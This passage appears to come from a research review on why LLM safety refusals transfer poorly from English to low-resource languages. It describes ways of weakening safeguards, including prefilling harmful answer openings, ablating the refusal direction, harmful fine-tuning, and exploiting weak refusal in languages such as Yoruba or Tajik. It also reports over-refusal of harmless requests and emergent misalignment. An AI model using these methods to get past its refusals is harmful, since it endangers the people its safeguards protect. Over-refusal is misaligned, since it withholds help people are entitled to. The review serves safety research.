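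The researchers gave both copies harmless requests that sound dangerous, and an AI judge chose the more helpful answer. The "safety cost" is how often the judge preferred the answer from the copy without safety training. A high safety cost in a language suggests that the safety training is active there, making answers more cautious than they need to be. The researchers did not measure whether these copies complied with harmful requests.

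The penalty was 57.9% in English, 41.5% in Chinese, 43.8% in Vietnamese, 41.4% in Arabic and 39.5% in Thai. Qwen's developer, Alibaba, is Chinese, and the base model was presumably trained on far more Chinese than Thai text. The English safety training nevertheless seems to have had about as little effect in Chinese as in Thai, so plentiful pretraining text was not enough for its effects to transfer.

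The released Qwen3-32B behaved differently. Yoon and colleagues compared it with a copy whose refusal direction had been removed and found a penalty of 55.6% in Chinese, close to the 57.4% in English, while the other three languages were between 44% and 47%. They attribute the higher Chinese figure to safety training in Chinese. That explanation fits the pattern, but the released model is four times as large, and its training data is secret.

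They offer a similar explanation for Thai in Llama-3.3-70B. Thai is the only non-English language in their main test that Meta officially supports. The model gave unsafe replies to 8.9% of harmful prompts in Thai, compared with 7.9% in English and 12.7–16.2% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Korean. But Thai was also the safest language for Gemma 3 and joint safest for Qwen2.5, which suggests the Thai prompts may simply be easier to refuse. The Chinese result is better evidence that safety examples matter separately from ordinary text.

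### Script and language family

Languages with little training text often also differ from English in script and family, so a gap that seems to come from scarce data could have another cause. Welo Data found the highest risk in Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan languages, but these are also among the languages with the least text.

Relatedness between languages does seem to help in pretraining. *ATLAS* (2025) measured how much training on one language improves a model's predictions in another. Pairs that share a script benefited most clearly, followed by pairs from the same family. A language such as Belarusian therefore benefits from Russian text as well as from its own small share of the training data.

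Later training may not follow the same rule. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) examined how models' scores in other languages changed after fine-tuning in Arabic. A model's starting score in a language explained 48% of the variation in its gains. Each extra 10 points at the start went with 4.5 points less improvement, because weaker languages had more room to improve. Once the researchers allowed for starting scores, Semitic languages, which are related to Arabic, gained less than unrelated ones, and similarity of script added almost nothing. The tests measured ability, so refusals may behave differently.

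There is less evidence for refusals. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found safety training partly effective in Belarusian but very weak in Bashkir and Tajik. All three languages are normally written in forms of the Cyrillic alphabet, so script alone cannot explain the difference. Language family might contribute, since Belarusian is closely related to Russian. Tajik is closely related to Persian, but Persian is usually written in Arabic script, so a model may have trouble connecting the two. In the Zurich team's results, Apertus learned to refuse in Swahili but remained almost as compliant as before in Zulu, even though both are Bantu languages written in the Latin alphabet, so a shared family and script did not make up for the missing examples.

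A cleaner test changes the script and keeps the language the same. *Script Gap* (2025) did this with health messages in Indian languages, which many people type in Latin letters. Models judged the urgency of these messages less accurately than in the native script, by an average of 8.6%, even though they had identified the symptoms in their written reasoning. They seemed to understand the messages but did not act on them reliably. Results for harmful requests also vary with script, but not in a consistent direction. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) often found weaker refusals when languages that use other scripts were written in Latin letters, while *IndicJR* (2026) found lower jailbreak success in Latin letters. "Low-resource" should therefore describe a language in a particular script, because a model may have been trained on plenty of Hindi but little of it in Latin letters.

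### Why refusal might weaken first

These results suggest that both shortages contribute, but they do not explain why scarce text would weaken refusal more than comprehension. The explanations below are inferences.

One possibility, raised earlier, is that refusing needs a stronger signal than recognising the subject does. Suppose a request produces a signal of average strength $\mu$ with random variation of size 1, and that a language with little text weakens the signal by a factor $k$. If the model refuses only when the signal exceeds a threshold $t$, then

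$$P(\text{right subject}) = \Phi(k\mu), \qquad P(\text{refusal}) = \Phi(k\mu - t),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below $z$. With $\mu = 3$ and $t = 1$, an English request ($k = 1$) has a 99.9% chance of being understood and a 97.7% chance of being refused. Halving the signal lowers the first figure to 93.3% and the second to 69.1%. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever refusal has the higher threshold. Safety training mostly in English would set that threshold to suit English signals.

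Even a small amount of Yoruba text contains questions followed by answers, so pretraining directly helps a model answer in Yoruba. The same text contains few examples of anyone declining to help with a crime, so refusal in Yoruba depends almost entirely on what the model learned during safety training, usually in another language.

Rare words may add to the problem, because the names of poisons and weapon parts appear less often in text than everyday phrases such as "how do I make". If a language has a thousandth as much text as English, a word that occurs 20,000 times in English might occur only 20 times in that language. The model could then recognise a request for instructions without recognising that the subject is dangerous. Its answer would be vague or mistaken, so rare words cannot explain cases in which the answer is specific and correct.

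If refusal does fail before comprehension, harmful compliance should be highest in languages with a moderate amount of text, because the model refuses when there is plenty of text and can't answer when there is almost none. Olmo's rates before the extra safety training roughly fit this. They were 8.5% in French and 10.2% in Chinese, between 34% and 39% in Arabic, Thai and Korean, and below 6% in Amharic, Armenian and Welsh. Llama-3.1-8B's rates fit less well. They were 5.8% in Vietnamese and 29.2% in Turkish, although both languages have plenty of text and neither is on Meta's list of supported languages. Something other than the amount of data must explain this fivefold difference.

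## Shallow safety training as the cause

If a shortage of data can't explain why Llama-3.1-8B was five times as compliant in Turkish as in Vietnamese, the cause may be how safety training changes a model. Researchers often call that change shallow, but they use the word to mean three things. Safety training might alter only the first few words of an answer. It might alter only a few weights, or move the model's activations in only a few directions. Or it might teach a rule that depends on the wording of the training examples, such as refusing any request that contains the word "bomb".

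Each of these can occur without the others. For example, changing a few weights can affect every word of an answer, and a rule about the word "bomb" can involve millions of weights. Each also has different consequences for other languages.

### The first words of an answer

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared versions of Llama 2 and Google's Gemma with and without safety training, using English prompts. The safety-trained models nearly always began their refusals with the same few words. Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of 330 harmful requests, and Gemma began with "I am unable" for 96.7%.

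Starting a reply with a refusal is enough to prevent most harmful answers, even from a base model, which has had no safety training. The base versions of Llama and Gemma gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of the requests. When each reply began with "I apologize, but I cannot" and the model continued from there, the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Pretraining had already taught the models how a refusal continues, so safety training only needed to teach them to begin one.

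To find out whether it had taught them anything more, the researchers gave both versions of each model a harmful request $x$ and the beginning of a harmful answer $y$. They then measured how far the two versions disagreed about the next token, using the KL divergence:

$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\text{safe}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{safe}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}.$$

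Here $y_{<k}$ is the answer before position $k$, and the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. $D_k$ is zero if the two versions predict the same probabilities. If safety training raises one token's probability from 1% to 90% and the other tokens' probabilities stay in the same proportions to each other, $D_k$ is about 3.8. If it raises the probability from 80% to 90% instead, $D_k$ is about 0.04.

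The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later in the answer. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would have. The probability of a whole harmful answer $h$ is a product,

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\,\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1),$$

where $h_1$ is its first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Training can make the product tiny by shrinking the first factor and leaving the second alone. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases. With 40 tokens, the figure was 57.0%.

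Ordinary safety training does little to prevent this. The example refusals people write don't begin with harmful instructions and then switch to refusing. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never receives a penalty for what it would have written after a different opening.

The mathematics of training is another reason safety training mostly affects the first few tokens. When a model trains on an example refusal, the push on the score of the correct next token is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives "I" a 1% chance of being the first word, the push is 0.99. If it gives "request" a 95% chance after "I cannot fulfill your", the push is 0.05. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for supervised fine-tuning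 and DPO, assuming that the base model is almost certain of every later token. In two Llama models, the average probability rose sharply after the first few tokens, but only to around 0.5, so the effect is probably weaker in practice than in the theorem.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the concentration of safety training in the first few tokens of an answer to next-token training itself, whatever the safety method. But some methods reach further into the answer. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 further on 256 harmful requests, and half the time the example reply began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before breaking off into a refusal. When the model was then given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful completions fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. With 40 tokens, it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. They also mixed in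 harmless instructions to keep the model helpful, and its win rate on ordinary instructions fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Newer methods have similar effects, so safety training does not have to concentrate its changes in the opening words, though it commonly does. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between positions 20 and 100. In *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, the divergence from the base model stayed high throughout answers to safety prompts and low on general ones. *ShallowDefend* (2026) keeps the change concentrated but moves it to a written assessment of the request, which the model produces before deciding how to respond.

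Two findings limit what shallow safety training can explain, even in English. First, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's activations separate harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answer gets longer. This separation appears mainly when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The activations can therefore still distinguish harmful answers after the model has stopped acting on that information. Second, safety training also affects answers that contain no refusal. Yoon and colleagues found almost no difference in refusals between models with and without safety behaviour on two of their three sets of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests. Yet on those two sets, an AI judge often preferred the answers from the models without safety behaviour, mainly because they were more practical and complete.

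### From an English opening to a Swahili answer

Suppose safety training uses only English and does nothing except make "I" a more likely first word after a harmful request. A Swahili refusal starts with different words, such as *samahani* ("sorry"), which this training doesn't directly make more likely. Given a harmful request in Swahili, the model might still begin with "I" and refuse in English. But if its habit of replying in the user's language is stronger, it will begin in Swahili, where the training hasn't made a refusal more likely. The later tokens then follow the base model's habit of completing the answer.

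Some earlier results fit this account, at least for small models. After English-only refusal training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 often failed to reply in the prompt's language, as might happen if it had learned to refuse by starting an English sentence. The 70-billion-parameter version rarely had this problem, so it must have learned something more general than an English phrase.

Few studies test the link directly. Qi and colleagues made their comparison in English, and nobody appears to have repeated it language by language, so applying its result to Swahili is an assumption. Yoon and colleagues did compare languages, but they judged whole answers rather than first words.

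Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, come closest to a direct test. They gave four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters harmful requests in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi, and calculated the probability that each model would begin its reply with any of a set of standard refusals, in English or the language of the request. The probability averaged 1.05% overall, with 3.57% in Hausa and about 0.2% in each of the other three languages. In one example, Mistral answered a harmful Swahili request in coherent, grammatical Swahili, so poor writing can't fully explain the low probability of refusal.

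The researchers conclude that the models fail to start a refusal in over 98.8% of cases. This conclusion is too strong, because a model can refuse in words that are not on the list, and an exact phrase of several tokens can have a low probability even when some kind of refusal is likely. The models also often repeated themselves, switched language or garbled the script, which lowers the probability of any sensible opening. Running the same calculation on English requests would show how much of the shortfall is due to language.

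*Decided Upstream, Written Late* examines Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and Indian languages. In each layer, the model sends each token through a few of 128 small sub-networks, called experts. For each language, the study picked out the ten experts in each layer whose use was most closely related to whether a request was harmful. In the middle of the network, English shared five to seven of its ten with each Indian language. In the last layer, which determines the next word, it shared zero to two. This is what one would expect if languages share the machinery for recognising harm but need separate machinery for writing a refusal.

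Some loss of overlap is unsurprising in the last layer, since last layers are mostly language-specific. But experts related to the type of harm still overlapped there about three times as much as expected by chance, while those related to harmfulness itself overlapped no more than chance. However, Sarvam-30B reasons before it answers, largely in English even when the request is in an Indian language. Because the output of such a model begins with reasoning, its decision to refuse may not depend on the first words of the visible answer.

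Two experiments would test the account more directly. One would repeat the KL comparison on Swahili requests, where the divergence at the first token should be much smaller than in English. The other would start the model's reply with *samahani, siwezi* ("sorry, I can't"). If the model then completes the refusal, only the opening was missing. If it answers the request instead, it probably models Swahili refusals poorly.

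### A change to few weights

Safety training could also be shallow in the sense that it changes very little of the network. The smallest change to a layer's matrix of weights $W$ has rank one, which means that two lists of numbers, $a$ and $b$, describe it completely:

$$(W + b a^{\top})x = Wx + (a \cdot x)\,b.$$

The rank of a weight change doesn't determine how broadly it affects the model's behaviour. A rank-one change adds a vector $b$ in proportion to how well the activation $x$ matches a pattern $a$, and a low-rank change is a sum of a few such pieces. Even a rank-one change will act on Swahili requests if $a$ matches a feature for weapons that every language shares, but not if $a$ matches features of English wording. Its effect also depends on $b$, which might push the model towards declining in general or only towards the word "I".

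In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They searched the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, for small units that mattered for refusing harmful requests but not for answering ordinary ones. Disabling these units raised the harmful compliance rate on translated AdvBench requests from 15.6% to 41.5% in Qwen and from 30.2% to 67.0% in Llama, averaged over all the languages tested. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen units made little difference.

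The units that serve both English and another language make up less than 0.3% of the total, and the models were safer in languages that shared more of them with English. Disabling these shared units raised compliance with harmful requests outside English by 9.5 points in Qwen and 6.4 in Llama. Miao and colleagues found a similarly sparse overlap in the pathways that carry safety signals between layers.

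The results in *Who Transfers Safety?* suggest that other languages rely only partly on the English units, although the paper concludes that they rely on them "strictly". Disabling the shared units had a much smaller effect than disabling all the safety units, even allowing for the inclusion of English in the larger figures. Part of each language's protection must come from elsewhere. Low overlap could also be a result of weak safety rather than its cause, since researchers will find few active refusal units for Nepali if the model rarely refuses in that language.

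A sparse or low-rank change isn't necessarily superficial in other ways. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that finding refusal in a few components doesn't show that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end, or that training has left the model's reasoning unchanged.

The main objection to blaming poor transfer on small changes to the model comes from detoxification. Li and colleagues used English-only DPO to train less than 2% of the parameters in the larger models they tested, and the models still produced less toxic text across 17 languages. Toxicity fell further in the two smallest models, where they trained every parameter, so the size of a change may affect how well it works. But even the small change transferred, probably because the neurons that produce toxic text work in many languages, as they do in mGPT. Small changes alone therefore can't explain why refusals transfer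 poorly. It is more useful to ask which features the training acts on and whether the other language uses them too.

### Rules tied to the wording of examples

Safety data contains easy clues about which requests to refuse. Words such as "exploit" and "vulnerability" are common in harmful requests, though they also occur in harmless ones. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) argues that models learn these clues before they learn to judge intent. Once the clues predict the refusal, the loss is small, so further training changes the model little. Small losses also limit how much training changes the later words of a refusal.

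If specific English words triggered refusals, models should refuse fewer harmless requests in other languages, where those words are missing. *TukaBench* (2026) found that models often refused nearly half of the harmless requests, and suggests that they may have been reacting to dangerous-sounding words. But refusal rates showed no clear difference between English and six African languages. If the models were reacting to words, the trigger seems to have been something that translation preserves, such as the words' meaning. The comparison is imperfect because the models also gave more irrelevant or incoherent replies in the African languages.

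Oppong and colleagues also ran a better test, which was to change the wording within one language. Native speakers rewrote the translated requests to suit local culture while keeping the harmful intent. The average probability of a standard refusal was 1.15% for the rewritten requests and 1.05% for the literal translations. Because the probability was already so low for the literal translations, rewording could hardly have reduced it. The experiment would be more informative in a language where the model usually refuses.

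A model could learn to use the language of a request to decide whether to refuse. If its training includes thousands of ordinary Thai questions with helpful answers, but refusals only in English, then Thai perfectly predicts a helpful answer, and the model may learn to answer any request in Thai. This is an inference, but it would explain why the English safety examples that Yoon and colleagues added to multilingual instructions had about as little effect in Chinese as in Thai. If it is right, multilingual instruction tuning without multilingual refusals could widen the safety gap even as it makes the model more useful.

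### Adding safety and losing it

Safety seems easier to lose across languages than to add. Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, found that harmful retraining in one language weakened refusals in others. They concluded that models store much of their safety behaviour in weights that languages share. That seems to conflict with the poor transfer of refusals from English, but a simple calculation shows how both can happen. Let

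$$P(\text{refusal in language } L) = c_L \times s,$$

where $c_L$ is the chance that a harmful request in that language activates the shared features strongly enough, and $s$ is the chance that those features then produce a refusal. Suppose $c_L$ is 0.98 for English and 0.5 for Zulu. Safety training that raises $s$ from 0 to 0.98 produces refusals of 96% in English and 49% in Zulu. If later training lowers $s$ to 0.1, the rates fall to about 10% and 5%. The gain looks like poor transfer and the loss looks like complete transfer, yet both act on the same shared step. After the loss, both rates are so low that the difference between the languages hardly shows.

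Safety may also be easier to lose than to gain. A base model already tends to answer harmful requests in every language it knows, so it has to learn to refuse them, and losing safety only restores its earlier behaviour. *AsFT* (2025) found a related imbalance in the weights. Moving them along the line between the versions of a model with and without safety training did little damage over a fairly long distance, but moving them in a harmful direction, almost at right angles to that line, quickly made the model unsafe.

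Training on harmless data can also weaken refusals, but the damage doesn't always spread to other languages. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) trained six small models on 1,000 harmless examples in each of nine languages, then tested every model in English and in its training language. Training Gemma-3-4B in English barely changed how often it complied with harmful English requests. After training in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese, but training in languages other than English generally made it more cautious in English. Llama-3.2-3B, however, complied with more harmful English requests whichever language it was trained in.

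The results suggest that safety depends partly on the language, to a degree that varies between models. If it depended only on one shared step, the models should have become less safe in all languages together. Changes in general ability did not explain the pattern, although the smallest Qwen model may have become worse at answering anything.

Results from Qi and colleagues suggest that harmless training can weaken safety by changing how a model's answers begin. Training Llama 2 to summarise conversations raised its harmful compliance rate from 1.5% to 23.4%. When they penalised changes to the first five tokens of each answer, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good. The same training hardly changed Gemma's rate, with or without the penalty. The penalty worked in English, where the model's refusals have familiar openings, but it might help less in a language where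 the model has no reliable refusal opening.

### Misbehaviour that crosses languages

Training a model to behave badly in one area can also make it behave badly in others. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) describe how GPT-4o gave malicious replies to unrelated questions after training on deliberately insecure code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and Wang and colleagues also found it in other conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models.

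A small change to a model can cause emergent misalignment. Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, produced it with rank-one changes in nine layers of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They also found that different misaligned models developed similar internal representations of misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* suggests why narrow training has broad effects. A model can learn to misbehave only on the subject of its training data, but general misbehaviour is a more stable and efficient solution.

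Emergent misalignment spreads across languages, though unevenly. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* reports an experiment on Tiny Aya, a family of 3.35-billion-parameter multilingual models. After harmful fine-tuning in English, misbehaviour appeared in all eight languages tested, including English, Hausa and Yoruba. It was stronger in languages whose representations overlapped more with a direction for misalignment inside the network. Refusals and detoxification also transfer better to languages with stronger links to the features that training changes, so good and bad behaviour may spread through a similar mechanism.

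It is less certain how much misbehaviour reached each language. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that results from the usual tests depend heavily on a small set of questions and on the choice of judge, and that the tests can count lost ability as misalignment. The risk of this error is greatest in languages such as Hausa and Yoruba, which a small model may write badly to begin with.

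Even so, a slight change made in English can alter a model's behaviour in Yoruba. One possible reason refusals spread less reliably is that safety training also teaches a model when not to refuse. Its data usually includes many harmless requests that the model should answer, which rewards a narrow rule for refusing, while the data that causes emergent misalignment may contain nothing to limit the bad behaviour. To test whether harmless examples keep refusals from spreading, researchers could train the same model in English once to refuse and once to misbehave, each with and without harmless examples in other languages.

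## A refusal direction shared between languages

Poppi and colleagues' retraining results suggest that languages share part of the mechanism that produces refusals. The refusal direction is the best-studied candidate for this shared part, because researchers can compute it separately in each language and compare the results. In several models it is nearly the same in languages as different as German and Thai, yet those models refuse far less often in some languages than in others.

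### Computing and comparing directions

As a formula, the refusal direction for one language at a chosen layer is

$$d = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} h(x),$$

where $H$ is the set of harmful requests, $S$ is the set of harmless ones, and $h(x)$ is the activation for request $x$. The harm score of a request is then $h(x) \cdot d / \lVert d \rVert$, where $\lVert d \rVert$ is the length of $d$.

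Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and activations for English requests average $(4, 5)$ when the request is harmful and $(1, 1)$ when it is harmless. The refusal direction is then $(3, 4)$, which has length 5. The average harm score is $(4 \times 3 + 5 \times 4)/5 = 6.4$ for harmful requests and 1.4 for harmless ones.

In a second language, the averages are $(5.5, 0)$ and $(4, -2)$, so the direction is $(1.5, 2)$. Researchers usually compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

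$$\cos(d, d') = \frac{d \cdot d'}{\lVert d \rVert \, \lVert d' \rVert} = \frac{3 \times 1.5 + 4 \times 2}{5 \times 2.5} = 1.$$

The directions are parallel, but the second is half as long, a difference that cosine similarity doesn't measure. Suppose scores vary by up to two points either side of their average. In English, harmful requests score between 4.4 and 8.4 and harmless ones between −0.6 and 3.4, so the ranges don't overlap. In the second language, measured along the English direction, the ranges are 1.3 to 5.3 and −1.2 to 2.8. These do overlap, so a parallel direction doesn't guarantee that the model can tell the two kinds of request apart.

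Strengthening a model's activity along this direction makes refusals more likely, and weakening it makes them less likely. Arditi and colleagues showed this in English in 2024 but left open whether it held in other languages.

### Nearly parallel directions in 14 languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) machine-translated English requests into 13 languages and tested models on 572 harmful requests in each. The refusal directions were roughly parallel across languages. Weakening the English direction greatly increased compliance with harmful requests in the other languages, and weakening the German, Chinese or Thai direction had about the same effect. Strengthening the English, German or Thai direction brought compliance close to zero in most languages.

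"Safety-aligned" in the title refers to languages in which a model already refuses reliably. Llama and Qwen do not refuse reliably in Yoruba, and a direction computed in Yoruba had little effect in most other languages. It worked better in Gemma, which refuses more Yoruba requests. However, refusals don't have to be very reliable for the direction to transfer. Llama complied with 25.0% of harmful requests in Japanese and 29.2% in Korean, but directions computed in either language still worked in many others.

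The table shows harmful compliance rates for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B before any intervention, with a score for how well each model separates harmful from harmless requests.

| Language | Llama, compliance (%) | Llama, separation | Qwen, compliance (%) | Qwen, separation | Gemma, compliance (%) | Gemma, separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 0.50 | 9.6 | 0.39 | 0.4 | 0.31 |
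| German | 3.5 | 0.22 | 13.5 | 0.24 | 1.4 | 0.29 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 0.24 | 21.0 | 0.21 | 4.5 | 0.28 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 0.23 | 14.9 | 0.20 | 3.1 | 0.28 |
| Korean | 29.2 | 0.25 | 23.4 | 0.22 | 7.9 | 0.29 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 0.32 | 74.0 | 0.29 | 56.6 | 0.23 |

### Whether poor separation explains the gap

Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests. Languages share the refusal direction, but in many of them the two kinds of request lie too close together for the model to respond to each correctly. In the researchers' plots, the harmful requests that the models did not refuse lay between the refused ones and the harmless ones. When the researchers shifted the activations of these requests towards those of refused requests, the models refused at least 75% of them in each of six languages, which did not include Yoruba.

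The separation scores support this explanation only partly. They are silhouette scores, which for a single activation equal

$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

where $a$ is its average distance from activations of the same kind and $b$ is its average distance from those of the other kind. The score is near 1 for tight, distant clusters and near 0 for clusters that run together. All three models separate requests best in English, as the explanation predicts. In Gemma, Yoruba also has the worst separation and by far the highest compliance.

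In Llama, though, the pattern reverses outside English. Of the five other languages in the table, German has the lowest separation and the lowest compliance, while Yoruba has the highest of both. Wang and colleagues suggest that Yoruba's separation score is high because its activations are tightly bunched. Tighter bunching can raise the score even when the two kinds are closer together. If $a$ is 3 and $b$ is 4, the score is 0.25, but if $a$ is 2 and $b$ is 2.8, it rises to 0.29.

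However, how easily a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones depends on the distance between the two groups relative to their spread, so tight bunching should make them easier to separate. The model would still fail to refuse harmful requests in Yoruba if the whole Yoruba cluster lay below the level that triggers a refusal in English. The problem would then be the position of the requests rather than their separation, which fits the finding by Aziz and colleagues that harm scores can separate requests in low-resource languages without producing refusals.

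The choice of harmless requests also affects the scores. Wang and colleagues took theirs from a set of ordinary instructions, which differ from harmful requests in subject and wording as well as in harmfulness. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) used harmless requests that resemble harmful ones more closely. In a Qwen model, this lowered the average AUC for detecting harm by 0.003 in English but by 0.276 in low-resource languages. The silhouette scores may therefore overstate how well harmful and harmless requests are separated in Yoruba.

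### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only one of the original 14 languages with very little text, so its results might not have applied to other such languages. Anastasiia Ivanova tested three more languages in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, using the same method on Qwen2.5-14B.

| Language | Harmful compliance (%) | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9 | 0.356 |
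| Belarusian | 24.7 | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5 | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 0.065 |

Here compliance rises as separation falls, except that Bashkir and Tajik are in reverse order. These results fit the poor-separation explanation much better than the Llama results do. The Yoruba score is less than a third of the 0.29 that Wang and colleagues found in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, so a language's separation score depends on the model and layer.

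The compliance rates count every reply that isn't a refusal, including useless ones. In Belarusian, for example, Qwen complied with about 24% of the requests, but its attack success rate was 16%. Translation errors could also have made some requests less harmful. Ivanova, who isn't a native speaker of the three languages, checked the machine translations using Russian, Turkish and Persian, and was least confident about Bashkir.

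Ivanova then weakened the direction from each of four languages and measured compliance in all four. The raw results are hard to compare because Qwen already complied with 92.0% of the Tajik requests, so its rate could rise by at most 8 points. In English it could rise by 95. Ivanova corrected for this ceiling by dividing each change by the room available:

$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}},$$

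where $c$ is the compliance rate as a fraction. A value of 1 means that every remaining refusal disappeared, 0 means no change, and a negative value means that the model refused more often than before. The table gives compliance in each language after the change, with $\Delta$ in brackets.

| Source of the direction | English (%) | Belarusian (%) | Bashkir (%) | Tajik (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
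| English | 99.8 (1.0) | 99.8 (1.0) | 97.7 (0.8) | 99.1 (0.9) |
| Belarusian | 93.2 (0.9) | 95.5 (0.9) | 89.5 (0.1) | 96.5 (0.6) |
| Bashkir | 5.9 (0.0) | 43.9 (0.3) | 72.2 (−1.3) | 84.6 (−0.9) |
| Tajik | 33.2 (0.3) | 71.9 (0.6) | 88.6 (0.1) | 92.0 (0.0) |

Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions have no reliable effect on refusal in any language, including their own. The Tajik direction did have some effect, however, raising compliance to 33.2% in English (95% confidence interval 29.6–37.2%) and removing more than half of the refusals in Belarusian.

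The correction also makes the figures for Bashkir and Tajik sensitive to small changes. If the test had 572 requests per language, Qwen refused only about 46 in Tajik, so one changed reply would alter $\Delta$ by about 0.02, compared with about 0.002 in English.

### The same last step, reached less often

The English row is the best evidence that languages share a mechanism for refusing. Qwen rarely refuses in Tajik, but weakening the English direction cut those refusals from about 46 to 5, so nearly all of them depended on it. Weakening Gemma's English direction similarly raised its compliance in Yoruba from 57% to 87%.

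The safety gap can therefore exist even if every language uses the same mechanism, as long as some languages activate it less often. In the earlier formula, $P(\text{refusal in language } L) = c_L \times s$, the shared direction is part of $s$. The differences between languages come from $c_L$, the chance that a harmful request produces a strong enough signal, and the shared direction does not determine how large that chance is.

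The results of strengthening the direction fit this account. Qwen's harmful compliance fell from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Gemma's fell from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Evidently, either strengthening the direction by a fixed amount was too little for many requests in these languages, or their activations also differed from English ones in other ways. The tests used only harmful requests, so they didn't measure whether the models also began refusing harmless ones.

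### Noise and filtered examples

A direction computed in Tajik might fail because Tajik refusals work differently, or because the estimate is wrong. An average over a limited number of requests always contains some error. That error hardly matters when the true averages are far apart, but it can be larger than the difference between them when they are close.

Suppose activations have $D$ numbers, each varying randomly by about 1, and the true averages are a distance $\delta$ apart. With $n$ harmful and $m$ harmless requests, the cosine similarity between the computed direction and the true one is roughly

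$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\delta^2 + D\,(1/n + 1/m)}}.$$

With $D = 5{,}000$ and 128 requests of each kind, the similarity is 0.91 if $\delta$ is 20 but only 0.41 if $\delta$ is 4. Reducing the harmful requests to 16 lowers these figures to 0.73 and 0.21. The numbers are invented, and real activations vary more in some directions than in others, but the estimate will generally be poor for a language with poor separation and few examples.

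Wang and colleagues' method can leave few examples in those languages. To make sure the direction reflected refusal, they first removed harmful requests if the model's reply was more likely to begin with another word than with one typical of refusals. Ivanova used the same method but does not report how many requests remained. If the filter matched the test results, it would have kept about 12% of the harmful requests in Bashkir and 8% in Tajik.

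Because of the filter, the Yoruba and English directions can be nearly parallel even if the model fails to refuse most harmful Yoruba requests. Suppose it refuses 10 of 100, and those 10 have activations much like English ones. A direction computed from them will be nearly parallel to the English direction. The calculation leaves out the other 90, which cause the safety gap. For Llama, the list of Yoruba refusal openings contained only "I", apparently the English pronoun. If so, the filter would have kept the Yoruba requests that Llama was likely to answer with an English refusal.

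Weakening the Bashkir direction made Qwen refuse more often in Bashkir, lowering compliance from 87.9% to 72.2%. Weakening a random direction usually has little effect on a model's behaviour, so noise probably isn't the whole explanation for Bashkir and Tajik. The Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one in the layer that Ivanova used (cosine similarity of about −0.01), but the two were more alike in later layers, so the best layer for English may be the wrong one for Bashkir.

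### Studies that find less similar directions

Oppong and colleagues averaged over all their harmful requests and found much less similarity. They compared the English direction with those for Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi in Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5. The cosine similarity was between −0.15 and 0.15 in 11 of the 12 combinations of language and model. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 0.46. In that case, the difference between harmful and harmless requests, measured along the English direction, was 27% as large as in English, which implies that the full Swahili difference was about 59% as long as the English one.

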